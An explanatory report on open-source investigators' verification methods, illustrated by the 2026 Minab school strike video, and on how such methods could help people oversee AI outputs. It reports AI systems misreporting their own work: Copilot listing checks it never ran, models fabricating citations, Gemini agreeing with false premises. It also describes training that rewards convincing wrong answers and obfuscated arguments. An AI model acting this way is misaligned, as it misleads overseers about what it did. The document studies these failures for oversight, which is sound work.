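# Open-source investigators' verification methods as a way to oversee AI claims

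## What open-source investigators do and the problem of overseeing AI

Open-source investigation establishes facts about events from publicly available material, such as social media posts, video footage, maps, satellite images and official records. Journalists, human rights researchers and police officers use it when they need to know what happened in a place where they were not present. People who supervise artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem, because they increasingly have to accept, reject or rate work that they could not have done themselves and cannot easily judge. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. Open-source investigators' methods may help with it, and a single disputed video can introduce most of them.

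### A missile video from Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli military operation against Iran, a strike on a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab killed around 175 people, most of them children. On 7 March President Donald Trump said Iran had done it. The next day Mehr, a semiofficial Iranian news agency, circulated a seven-second clip of a missile hitting a building near the school. The clip was directly relevant to the question of who was responsible, but it came from one side of the dispute.

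Bellingcat, an investigative collective that often works with news organisations, was the first group to analyse it. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) describes the checks, drawing on an interview with Carlos Gonzales, Bellingcat's head of research.

An investigator begins by establishing who first posted an item and when. Mehr's release gives only the latest date on which somebody could have filmed the clip, and old or distant images often circulate as new ones. In the days after the strike, accounts that favour restoring Iran's monarchy shared a photograph that supposedly showed a failed Iranian rocket launch from the base beside the school. The photograph, which showed snowcapped mountains, came from Zanjan, roughly 800 miles away. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) recounts that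 episode and describes a routine check on a different Minab video, which shows the crowd outside the ruined school. The writer ran screenshots from several points in that video through Google, Bing and Yandex, and found that it had first appeared on 28 February. Such a search can expose a recycled video, but it cannot prove that no earlier copy exists.

Investigators next check where and when a clip was filmed. Bellingcat's researchers compared the trees, buildings, walls, power poles and cables in the missile clip with satellite imagery, by eye, and concluded that the camera had pointed towards the school. The Associated Press, in a report in the San Mateo Daily Journal, also placed the camera at a site next to the school, citing a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles. Bellingcat's researchers then worked out the time of day from the shadows and compared it with the reported time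 of the strikes. They also looked for signs that somebody had altered the clip or generated it with AI, and found none.

Most of the other evidence came from the weapon. A Bellingcat researcher, Trevor Ball, identified the missile as a Tomahawk. Among the countries fighting in this war, only the United States has Tomahawks, and its military had acknowledged firing them in the campaign. The White House pointed to Trump's remark that other countries have them too. Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia and the Netherlands do, but none of them was a party to the war. An outside expert, Jeffrey Lewis, judged the missile consistent with a Tomahawk, but OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) noted that the quality of the clip made a precise identification difficult. The New York Times later found a US Defense Department code on missile fragments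 in photographs taken near the school. Those photographs came from Iran's state broadcaster, so they are not entirely independent of the clip, which an Iranian news agency had released.

Finally, the clip does not show the strike on the school. It shows a missile hitting another building in the same walled compound, probably a clinic, while smoke already rises from the direction of the school. Gonzales's team therefore concluded that a missile had hit the area next to the school, and that the school was *likely* hit in the same attack. The second conclusion is an inference, which needed more footage to support it. *Two Waves of Bombing*, a later Bellingcat investigation, drew on new videos, one of them filmed from about 2.5 kilometres away, in which at least ten missiles land in the area. It also applied the shadow method to footage of the damaged school, and the result suggested that the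 first wave of strikes had hit the school.

The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, objected on 10 March that open source was "not the place to determine what did or did not happen". A day later, news emerged that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September a United Nations fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The investigators' conclusion has held up well so far, but one case doesn't establish a success rate. Several teams that analysed the 2023 explosion at Gaza's al-Ahli hospital contradicted one another.

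### The four stages and the growth of the field

Definitions of the field differ mostly in minor ways. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi (2025), in *The rise of open-source intelligence*, define open-source intelligence (OSINT) as a set of practices for collecting, validating and exploiting publicly available information to meet somebody's need to know. "Publicly available" includes material for sale, such as commercial satellite images. They distinguish OSINT from raw open-source information using the example of a photograph of a destroyed tank. The photograph, reposted with the name of the Telegram channel it came from, is information. It becomes OSINT when someone has validated the source, worked out what the picture means in the wider war and passed the result to people who can use it. Bellingcat prefers the term "open-source investigation", partly to keep its distance from government and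 corporate intelligence. The abbreviation OSINT is used for both.

Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther (2024), in *OSINT Research Studios*, divide the work into four stages:

1. **Discovery** is finding material that bears on the question. The New Lines writer started by scanning the Telegram channels where Iranians post eyewitness videos, and Bellingcat had been following the build-up of weapons around Iran since January.
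2. **Verification** is testing whether the material shows what people claim it shows. The checks on the Minab clip belong here.
3. **Archiving** is saving the material and the details of where it came from, because posts disappear.
4. **Reporting** is publishing the conclusion, ideally with enough of the working for a reader to follow it.

Investigators spend most of their time on discovery and verification. In practice, they don't follow a strict order, because they have to look for more material when a check fails, and a post may be gone if they wait until the end to save it.

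Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi trace open-source investigation to Renaissance Venice and to the military staffs of the late nineteenth century, which read their adversaries' newspapers systematically. Its present form dates from around 2011. Commercial satellite imagery had become available in the previous decade, and during the Arab Spring uprisings in the Middle East and North Africa, people filmed events on their phones and posted the results. The Syrian civil war then made reporting on the ground too dangerous for many journalists while producing an enormous amount of footage. Independent groups such as Storyful, Forensic Architecture, Bellingcat and the Syrian Archive worked out the techniques, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*, and teams at the New York Times, the Washington Post, the BBC, Le Monde and other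 large outlets followed.

The International Criminal Court and Amnesty International now use these methods too, according to Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero. Alexa Koenig, a law researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told them that war crimes cases can take years or decades to build, so quick and careful reporting may preserve clues that prosecutors need much later. Police investigators follow a stricter rule because, from the start, they have to collect material in a way that a court will admit.

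Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi argue that enthusiasts for open-source intelligence confuse the availability of data with the ability to produce intelligence from it, which takes expertise, analytic skill and coordination. The same caution applies to any plan to have people who oversee AI use open-source investigators' methods.

### Scalable oversight

*Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding the behaviour people want from an AI system even when they cannot efficiently judge that behaviour. They may lack the expertise, money or time. For example, a reader without medical training cannot tell whether a summary of drug trials is sound. A specialist could, but might need a week to study the trials, and there may be ten thousand summaries to check.

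The word "rewarding" refers to how developers train these systems. For some tasks, a program can mark the answer, for example by running tests on code. Nobody has a formula for good research advice or a fair summary, so developers ask people to judge these. Usually, raters compare two outputs and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the model being trained so that its outputs score well on those predictions.

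This works only to the extent that raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a rater looks at 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong, and recognises 10 of the wrong ones. The rater approves the other 90, so 20 wrong answers earn full marks. Training then pushes the model to gain the 10 missing approvals. The model can get those 10 answers right, which leaves 20 errors, or it can write them so that the rater no longer notices the mistakes, which leaves all 30. The score rises to 100 in both cases, so it cannot show which one happened. Where a convincing wrong answer is easier to learn than a right one, training will tend to produce convincing wrong answers, even if the system has no intention to deceive.

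More ratings from the same people would not help, because they would miss the same mistakes. Most proposals try to strengthen the overseer, the person who has to accept, reject or rate the output. In debate, which UK AISI counts among the most promising methods, AI systems argue opposing sides and a judge decides between them. Google DeepMind calls the use of AI to strengthen human supervision "amplified oversight", and has run fact-checking experiments on what kind of help makes people more accurate. However, an assistant that helps the overseer check is itself an AI system, so its claims also need some support.

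### The parallel and its two conditions

Without having seen the missile land in Minab, Bellingcat's researchers reached a justified conclusion about who bombed the school through a series of checks, each easier than that question. No one with only a laptop could answer the question directly, but most people could compare two pictures and tell whether certain power poles stand beside a certain wall in the satellite image. The proposal is that an overseer could check an AI output in the same way. Someone who could not have produced the output, and cannot tell whether it is right by reading it, would break it into claims and check each one by means within their reach, perhaps with AI assistants doing some of the searching. They would then reach a justified decision to accept or reject the whole output.

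The method is appealing partly because it requires little trust in the source. Mehr had an obvious interest in what the clip seemed to prove, but the researchers could use it without first deciding whether Mehr was honest. Similarly, an overseer might test whether a particular claim passes a particular check without deciding whether the AI system is truthful in general.

Easier checks can still require judgment. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warn that very small subtasks may suit investigations badly because the people doing them lose the context, so they give their own volunteers larger pieces of work. Somebody also has to put the answers together and notice, as Gonzales's team did, that evidence of a missile next to the school doesn't show that a missile hit the school. No published experiment seems to have tested the whole workflow as a way of overseeing AI, so the case for it has to rest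 on evidence about its parts and an argument that those parts would also work for that purpose.

That argument depends on two conditions. The first is that the claim can be checked against evidence other than the AI's own word. Investigators could check the Minab clip against trees and walls in satellite images that Mehr had no part in producing. A video also records physical details of the scene, such as shadows that vary with the time of day, but a sentence from an AI system has no such details and needs outside evidence. If the sentence reports what a published study found, the overseer can read the study. If it reports that a test passed, there may be a log, which is stronger evidence if the system could not have written or edited it. But there may be nothing to compare with a system's account of why it chose one answer over another.

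Investigators can lose access to even good outside evidence. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs was withholding all its imagery of the Middle East from the public at the US government's request. Alison Killing, a reporter at the Financial Times, told Columbia Journalism Review that far less footage had come out of Gaza and Iran than out of Syria and Ukraine, so investigators had lost the chance to cross-reference.

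The other condition is that checking must be easier than producing. The New Lines writer spent about half an hour moving along one boulevard in Google Earth, looking for a building that matched the video of the crowd. Then a match by someone else turned up on Telegram, with the trees, the curb and the structure lined up against the satellite image, and confirming the location went much faster. Finding the place meant searching a street, while checking a proposed place meant comparing two pictures. (The shortcut had a cost. The article says that three people reached the same coordinates independently, but its writer had seen a posted match before finishing.)

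Many AI outputs may lack this property. A system could hand over a complete record of a month's work that would take the overseer a month to read, so having the evidence would leave them no better off. UK AISI describes a worse possibility, called "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest system might make an argument whose mistake even an honest AI system could not efficiently point out.

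## Finding the original source and keeping a repeatable record

Source tracing is one of the easiest checks an investigator can make, and sometimes it is enough on its own. For example, the photograph of a supposed rocket failure beside the Minab school was no longer evidence once somebody showed that it came from Zanjan. Investigators can check the links that AI systems attach to their answers in the same way, since each link is a claim about where a statement came from. Tracing can also go wrong. In a series of experiments, people who searched online to check a false story became more likely to believe it.

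### Tracing a photo or video

Investigators usually start with a reverse image search. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, from the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), explains that tools such as Google's image search and TinEye turn an image's colours, shapes, textures and patterns into a digital fingerprint and look for matches in their databases. For a video, investigators search with screenshots, as the New Lines writer did. The method finds only images that the search company has already indexed, so a search for a clip that an eyewitness posted ten minutes ago will probably return nothing, and the investigator learns very little from that.

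If there are matches, the investigator looks for the oldest and follows links back towards the first upload. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual by the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends calling the result the "first copy found online" rather than the first copy online. An earlier copy may have disappeared, or people may have shared the file by email or in private groups before anyone posted it publicly. The person who uploaded a photograph may also not have taken it.

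The next thing to check is the metadata, the information that a camera or program stores with a file, such as the creation date and sometimes the coordinates. Most social media platforms remove it. Platforms also tend to convert uploaded videos, and the metadata then describes the converted file. Telegram keeps image metadata, according to *Seven Deadly Sins of Bad Open Source Research*, a list of common failings that Bellingcat wrote and the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) republished. The original post is therefore worth finding even when a repost shows the same picture, because it may still have metadata that the repost lacks. Metadata is also easy to edit, so a date found there needs support from another source.

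Investigators also check the account that posted the item. If its owner claims to be filming a war from inside the country, the account's other posts should be consistent with that. The Berkeley Protocol suggests looking at who funds the source and whether it has connections with a party to the conflict. An item by an unknown author may still be usable, since investigators can check the footage itself.

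Graphic footage is the most urgent to save, because platforms are especially likely to delete it and it can be the best evidence of a crime. Bellingcat considers third-party archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine the most trustworthy, presumably because the investigator has no control over the saved copy. These archives often fail to save videos and content from several social media platforms, in which case a screenshot is better than nothing.

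### What the record has to contain

The Berkeley Protocol recommends more thorough records than most journalists would keep, because its readers may have to defend their work in court years later. For material that might become evidence, the advance version, published in 2020 before the final edition in 2022, requires at least the web address, the page's source code, and a capture of the full page showing the date and time. Good practice is to also keep the embedded images or videos, their metadata, relevant comments around the post, the collector's name and computer network address, and a hash value.

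A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so two people who get the same hash can be confident that they have the same file. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the investigator saved it, but it is not evidence that the scene in the file is real.

Investigators then keep the original untouched and work on copies. They record everyone who has held the file and what each person did with it, a record lawyers call the chain of custody. The Protocol repeats IT specialists' usual advice to keep three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different place.

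It also asks investigators to keep a log of the search. The log should contain the question they wanted to answer, the facts they started from, any assumptions (marked as such), and the search terms and search engines that led to relevant material. They don't have to record every result, which would be a lot of work for little benefit. When they use an automated tool, though, they should always record its name, its version and the information they entered.

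To verify an item, investigators following the Protocol examine its source, file and content, then check whether the three are consistent. Examining the source covers most of the tracing described above. They check the file for signs of alteration. In the content, they look for details they can check objectively, such as the weather on a given day, and ask whether the item contradicts itself and whether outside information supports it. They also have to watch for circular reporting, in which several outlets seem to confirm a claim but all got it from the same place.

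Three of the seven failings on Bellingcat's list concern sources and records: posting material without its original source, failing to archive it, and editing footage. During the war in Ukraine, many popular accounts reposted Telegram videos without links, so nobody could trace them to the first upload. Some accounts also added their own watermark, which makes a reverse image search less reliable, and others cut clips together or put music over them. Bellingcat's researchers used the sound in footage of the shooting of Abelardo Liz, a Colombian journalist, to work out where the gunfire had come from. Adding music would have destroyed that evidence, and the person adding it could not have known. The other four failings are letting a cause distort the work, missing the context of routine events, misusing tools, and racing to be first.

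### Lateral reading

Investigators also have to judge sources that are mostly text, such as the website of an unfamiliar organisation. They can read the site closely, or they can leave it almost immediately and look up what others say about whoever runs it. Researchers call the second method lateral reading because it involves opening new browser tabs next to the first one.

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians is a splinter group, with perhaps 200 to 500 members, that broke away over adoption by same-sex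 couples. In another task, participants had to work out who was behind minimumwage.com. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which describes its research as nonpartisan but was created by a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College's page (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
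| Average score for judging the Academy's page (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average score on minimumwage.com, before any hint (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Average time to reach the Employment Policies Institute | 51 seconds | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Share who traced the site to the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |

All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, while half the historians wavered and 60% of the students preferred the College. The fact-checkers did better while reading less, leaving the College's page after about half a minute on average. One left after eight seconds.

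A list of references misled the historians, and one could also mislead readers of AI-written reports, since an AI system can produce a similar list in seconds. Seven of the ten historians commented on the list under the College's article, and generally took it as a sign of quality. One said that the references to professional journals reinforced her sense that the site was genuine. But the ten references included two news blogs and an online dictionary, and listing real journals doesn't show that they support the article.

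The study is small, and the fact-checkers do this kind of work for a living, so we can't tell from it how much another group would gain by copying them. But two historians who also left the College's page within half a minute worked out its political position, which suggests that the method matters as well as professional experience.

Leaving a page to check it elsewhere doesn't help if the search only returns results from the same organisation. One historian tried to read laterally by typing "minimum wage.com" into Google, and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added "conservative?", got another page of the same, and gave up.

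### Why searching can raise belief in false stories

The historian's problem is common. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments, run between late 2019 and late 2021, in which Americans saw popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and judged whether the main claim was true. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online made them 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, an increase of 5.7 percentage points.

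In the second experiment, each person rated an article, searched, and then rated it again. Of those who had correctly rated an article as false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false or misleading. When new participants rated the same articles three to six months later, searching still raised belief in them by 6.6 points. In an experiment on COVID-19 stories, the rise was 6.7 points.

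In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results, and belief in false articles rose by 10.7 points. The increase was concentrated among people whose results included news sites rated unreliable by NewsGuard, a company that scores news outlets. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. This comparison can't prove that the results caused the belief, because participants chose their own search terms and those who got unreliable results may have differed in other ways.

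Aslett and colleagues explain the pattern with "data voids", topics for which a search engine finds many unreliable pages and few good ones. Unreliable outlets copy stories from one another, and fact-checks are published late or not at all. The wording of a search can also lead people into a data void. One false article in the experiment warned of an "engineered famine", a phrase that reliable outlets are unlikely to use. None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those that included "engineered" did. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of that gap arose because searches returned the original article itself, but with that article excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

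Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. A check is only useful if it helps people tell true from false. In the second experiment, searching made them worse at this, because it added 7.1 points to belief in false articles and only about 2 points to belief in true ones.

These results warrant caution, partly because the fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. Search engines have also changed since 2021. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect. After searching, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible, with the average score for content falling from 2.2 to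 1.9. The two results could both be right if searching moves people towards whatever the search returns.

The fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study avoided much of this danger by searching for the organisation instead of the claim, and by choosing carefully among the results. Similarly, an overseer checking a sentence from an AI system would probably do better to search for the study or event behind it, in different words, than to paste the sentence into a search engine.

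### Checking the links in an AI answer

When an AI answer cites a web page, the overseer has to check that the page exists, supports the claim, and doesn't itself derive from the AI's output. Recent measurements suggest that all three checks are worth making.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. ("Deep research" agents are AI systems that search many pages and write a long report with citations.) A dead link isn't always fabricated, because real pages disappear too, and an archive may hold a copy. The paper also quotes earlier figures for how often cited pages support the claims attached to them, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Those figures apply only when the page can be retrieved. If 10 of 100 links were fabricated and 90%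 of the other pages supported their claims, an overseer would find support for only 81 of the 100. On a different test of 100 tasks taken from real use of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

A quick look at a report's links often won't show whether the sources support its claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and scored separately whether each link worked, was on topic and supported the claim. Factual support was the hardest of the three. It got worse when the models searched more, while the scores for working links and relevance stayed about the same. So an overseer who clicks on a few links and sees relevant pages may be most reassured by the reports based on the most searching, which most need a closer reading.

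The last check, for independence, is the AI version of looking for circular reporting. RNZ (2025) reported that the news agency AFP had found a fake image of a protest that someone made with Google's Gemini, and that Gemini then identified the image as genuine. Microsoft's Copilot made the same mistake. A cited page can also be part of a data void. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. The links worked and the pages supported the claim, so only checking who published them would have caught the error.

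AI systems aren't necessarily worse than search engines in this respect. In a test by NPR and NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, according to Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that leading models checked facts poorly even with web search and advanced reasoning. Good, curated evidence helped more than a more capable model did, which suggests that a model's accuracy, like a person's, depends heavily on what the search returns.

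### The Tow Center's test of seven chatbots

In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether chatbots could trace photographs to their source. The researchers showed ten photographs by professional photojournalists to seven chatbots (two versions of ChatGPT, plus Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot) and asked whether each image was real and where, when and by whom it was taken. A fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search. Only 14 of 280 queries (5%) produced the correct location, date and photographer. GPT-5, the newest model, did best and was completely right just over a quarter of the time.

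The main reason was that the chatbots generally didn't run a reverse image search, although GPT-5 sometimes appeared to. They described the picture in words and then searched for those words, which loses most of the information in a photograph. One version of ChatGPT labelled a Moroccan kitchen damaged by an earthquake in 2023 as one in Ukraine after Russian shelling, because "partially collapsed ceiling" describes both.

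An early mistake tended to spoil the steps that followed. One of the photographs showed people walking through the 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain. Perplexity used the Spanish number plate, the buildings and the muddy water to identify the flood, then searched for photographers who had covered it. This was the only one of the ten photos for which it got the complete answer. Grok found many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt with the words "Venice Beach". It narrowed its search to Venice in California or Italy, and because the other clues looked European, it settled on floods in Venice, Italy. Each later step was reasonable given the one before, but an overseer who read only the conclusion would have had no reason to suspect that the error came from the T-shirt.

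Every model also labelled at least one of these real photographs as AI-generated, and one version of ChatGPT did so for six of the ten. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph from Gaza on the grounds that a "thorough reverse search" hadn't found it in reputable outlets. This kind of error is particularly hard for an overseer to check, because a claim that a search found nothing gives the reader no page to open. The reader has to trust that GPT-5 ran the search and that the search was thorough.

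Copilot's answer about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar shows how misplaced that trust can be. It said that "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow, and it listed the checks behind this conclusion: extracting metadata from the image, running reverse searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, using Bellingcat's tool for analysing shadows, and searching US copyright records. The list looked much like the record investigators are expected to keep under the Berkeley Protocol, but Copilot had made it up. The researchers had uploaded a screenshot that contained no such metadata.

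Nobody seems to have repeated the Tow Center's test with 2026 models. The closest equivalent is a trial that Full Fact began in February 2026. Before publishing each fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, many about images and videos. For example, ChatGPT matched a video of a fire near Glasgow's main station to footage that an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted in October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. Full Fact didn't report how many answers were right, so an error rate can't be calculated.

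The companies objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a channel for software developers and had often supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the claims when Google retested them. The objection about old models is fair, and newer ones may well do better. The retest is less convincing because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company about the errors. By then Full Fact's articles were online, and Full Fact had already found in its trial that several models that had previously been wrong gave correct answers once they could cite those articles.

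### Rewording the question

A record is repeatable if another person can follow it and get the same result. Chatbots make this difficult. Staff at WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, give an example in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*. They showed Gemini a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv and asked a neutral question, and it identified the scene correctly. But when they wrote that they had read that the photograph was from the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and made up supporting details.

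This is like pasting a false headline into Google, because the wording of the question brings back support for the error it contains. WITNESS also found that the same test could give a different answer on a later date, and that models accepted synthetic places and false timestamps. These are individual examples chosen to illustrate a problem, and they don't show how often it happens. For the more systematic *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of them. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, and the models varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

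An overseer can run a quick version of the WITNESS test by asking the question neutrally, then asking it again with a false suggestion included. If the verdict changes, even the first verdict is weak evidence.

### An audit trail when an AI does the searching

The Copilot case suggests that a model shouldn't write its own log, because a list of checks it produces is another output that somebody has to verify. The software that runs the searches can keep the record. For each step, it can save the exact query, the time, the name and version of the tool, the addresses returned, and a copy of each page the model opened, with a hash. The record has to be stored where the model can't edit it. This is the Berkeley Protocol's rule for automated tools, and the same reasoning favours a third-party archive over an investigator's own screenshot.

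Such a log would have exposed Copilot's answer immediately, because it would have contained no TinEye search. It would also show when a system could have searched but didn't. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, some chatbots gave wildly inaccurate answers about it, including "That didn't happen".

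The record also needs the model's version and the full wording of every question people asked it. Even then, another person may not get the same answer. For most findings this doesn't matter, as long as someone can check the evidence without the model. The New Lines writer, for example, could confirm the Telegram match for the Minab street without knowing how anyone had found it. Similarly, it doesn't matter how a model reached a page if the overseer can open the saved copy, find the passage and judge whether it supports the claim. For a photograph, the overseer can run the reverse image search, and ideally a second person repeats it without knowing the first result.

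Negative findings, such as "no earlier copy exists" or "no reputable outlet published this", depend on how someone searched, so the overseer needs to see the queries and try others. A log showing just two searches, both using the original claim's wording, would be weak evidence for either finding.

Systems that divide the work among several AI agents also need a record of what each agent passed to the next. Without it, an overseer who finds a wrong citation may not know whether the searcher, the summariser or the writer introduced the error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) presents a method for identifying the responsible agent and applies it to three open-source research systems. Its evaluation takes up to ten sentences per agent from each of 20 reports, because checking every sentence would be impractical.

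Overseers will often have to sample too. Suppose a report has 200 citations, of which 20 don't support their claims. Someone who checks 20 citations at random will miss every bad one about 11% of the time. Even when the sample includes a bad citation, it will usually miss most of the others. Random checks are a reasonable way to estimate how careful a system has been overall, but the few citations on which a decision depends need checking one by one.

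## Establishing where and when an image was made

When a reverse image search finds no earlier copy of a photograph, investigators work from what the picture shows. Working out where it was taken is called geolocation, and working out when is called chronolocation. Geolocation is much older than the internet. The explorer Frederick Cook claimed to have made the first ascent of Denali, in Alaska, in 1906, and offered as proof a photograph he said showed the summit. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) recounts how matching the photograph to a different mountain helped to discredit him.

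### Proposing places and eliminating them

Investigators usually start with a large area and eliminate most of it. The language on a sign or the design of a utility pole may narrow the location to a few countries. For example, an expert in Talreja and colleagues' study noted that short roadside posts with a vertical reflector and a black cap are found in Austria and the former Yugoslav countries. The expert was certain that another scene was in Argentina and thought it was probably in the Córdoba mountains, then compared the angles of the ridge and the road with the map and proposed one provincial road in San Luis.

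Once investigators have a candidate location, they compare it with the picture feature by feature. Skylines are especially useful because they hardly change, and Google Earth can show the terrain from roughly where the camera would have been. Road layouts change slowly. Buildings are more distinctive, but a missing building may only mean that the satellite image is older or newer than the photograph, whereas a missing mountain rules the place out. Matches need more care because flat roofs and power lines are everywhere, so a match is convincing when several features are arranged the same way in the photograph and at the candidate location.

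Finding the candidate location takes most of the work, as it did for the New Lines writer in Minab. Suppose an investigator knows only that a ridge lies somewhere in a region of 100 by 100 kilometres. At one minute per square kilometre, searching it all would take 10,000 minutes, or about four working weeks. If another person or an AI system proposes the right square kilometre, the investigator can compare it with the picture in a few minutes.

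### "Anatomy of a Killing"

In July 2018 a video began to circulate showing soldiers leading away two women and two young children, blindfolding them and shooting them. Cameroon's government dismissed it as "fake news". The BBC's Africa Eye team investigated and published its findings that September as "Anatomy of a Killing". CJR (2018) describes the steps of the investigation.

The reporters started with the mountain range in the background. A source in Cameroon told them it looked like a ridge in the north of the country, and they confirmed the match on Google Earth. They then matched trees, roads and buildings to satellite images of a place near the town of Zelevet, close to the Nigerian border. Daniel Adamson, the team's series producer, said in *How to get started with open-source investigations* that the team had worked on this with a group of independent analysts online.

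Satellite images also helped date the killings. The walls around one building in the video did not exist in November 2014, so the killings happened after that. CJR reports that another building disappeared after February 2016, which set the latest possible date. A footpath in the video appears in satellite images only between January and April, according to the BBC's posts, which the Spanish news site El Plural reproduced. This left the whole dry season of early 2015 and at least the start of the next one, and the BBC judged early 2015 more probable. The soldiers' shadows then narrowed the date to between 20 March and 5 April 2015.

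The government had also claimed that its soldiers carried different guns and wore different camouflage from those in the video. The BBC showed that some Cameroonian soldiers used those rifles, and found Facebook photographs of soldiers in the region wearing that camouflage. In August, before the BBC published, the government changed its position and announced the arrest of seven soldiers. The announcement supports the conclusion about who was responsible, but it isn't evidence for the sixteen-day range, which depends on the shadows.

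### Calculating the date from a shadow

A shadow gives the sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon. On flat ground:

tan(elevation) = height / shadow length

The elevation depends on the place, the date and the time:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) · sin(declination) + cos(latitude) · cos(declination) · cos(hour angle)

The declination is the latitude at which the sun passes directly overhead on a given date. It ranges from about −23.4° in late December to +23.4° in late June, and is zero at the equinoxes. The hour angle is the time before or after solar noon, when the sun is highest, converted to degrees at 15° per hour.

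In an invented example, a man 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow of 1.8 metres at 11° north, roughly the latitude of Zelevet. The tangent of the sun's elevation is 1, so the elevation is 45°. On 20 March the declination is about zero, so the first term disappears and cos(hour angle) = 0.707 / 0.982 = 0.720. The hour angle is therefore 43.9°, or 2 hours and 56 minutes from solar noon, which means the sun is at that height at 9:04 and 14:56 solar time. To convert these to clock time, the investigator needs the longitude, the time zone and a small correction for the time of year.

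The same shadow length fits other dates just as well:

| Date | Declination | Solar times when the shadow equals the man's height | Direction of the morning sun, clockwise from north |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December | −23.4° | 10:02 and 13:58 | 140° |
| 20 March (and about 23 September) | 0° | 9:04 and 14:56 | 101° |
| 5 April (and about 7 September) | +6° | 8:59 and 15:01 | 93° |
| 21 June | +23.4° | 8:58 and 15:02 | 68° |

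At this latitude the man's shadow equals his height twice a day all year, so the length alone fits hundreds of possible moments. Even a reliable clock would hardly help narrow down the date, because the time this happens in the morning moves by only six minutes between 20 March and 21 June, and measuring the shadow 10% too long would shift the calculated time by about eleven minutes. Sloping ground or a poor guess at the man's height can cause errors of a similar size.

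The direction of the shadow is much more useful. An investigator who has already found the place can read the road's direction from a satellite image and measure the shadow against it. The date then follows without any clock:

sin(declination) = sin(latitude) · sin(elevation) + cos(latitude) · cos(elevation) · cos(direction of the sun)

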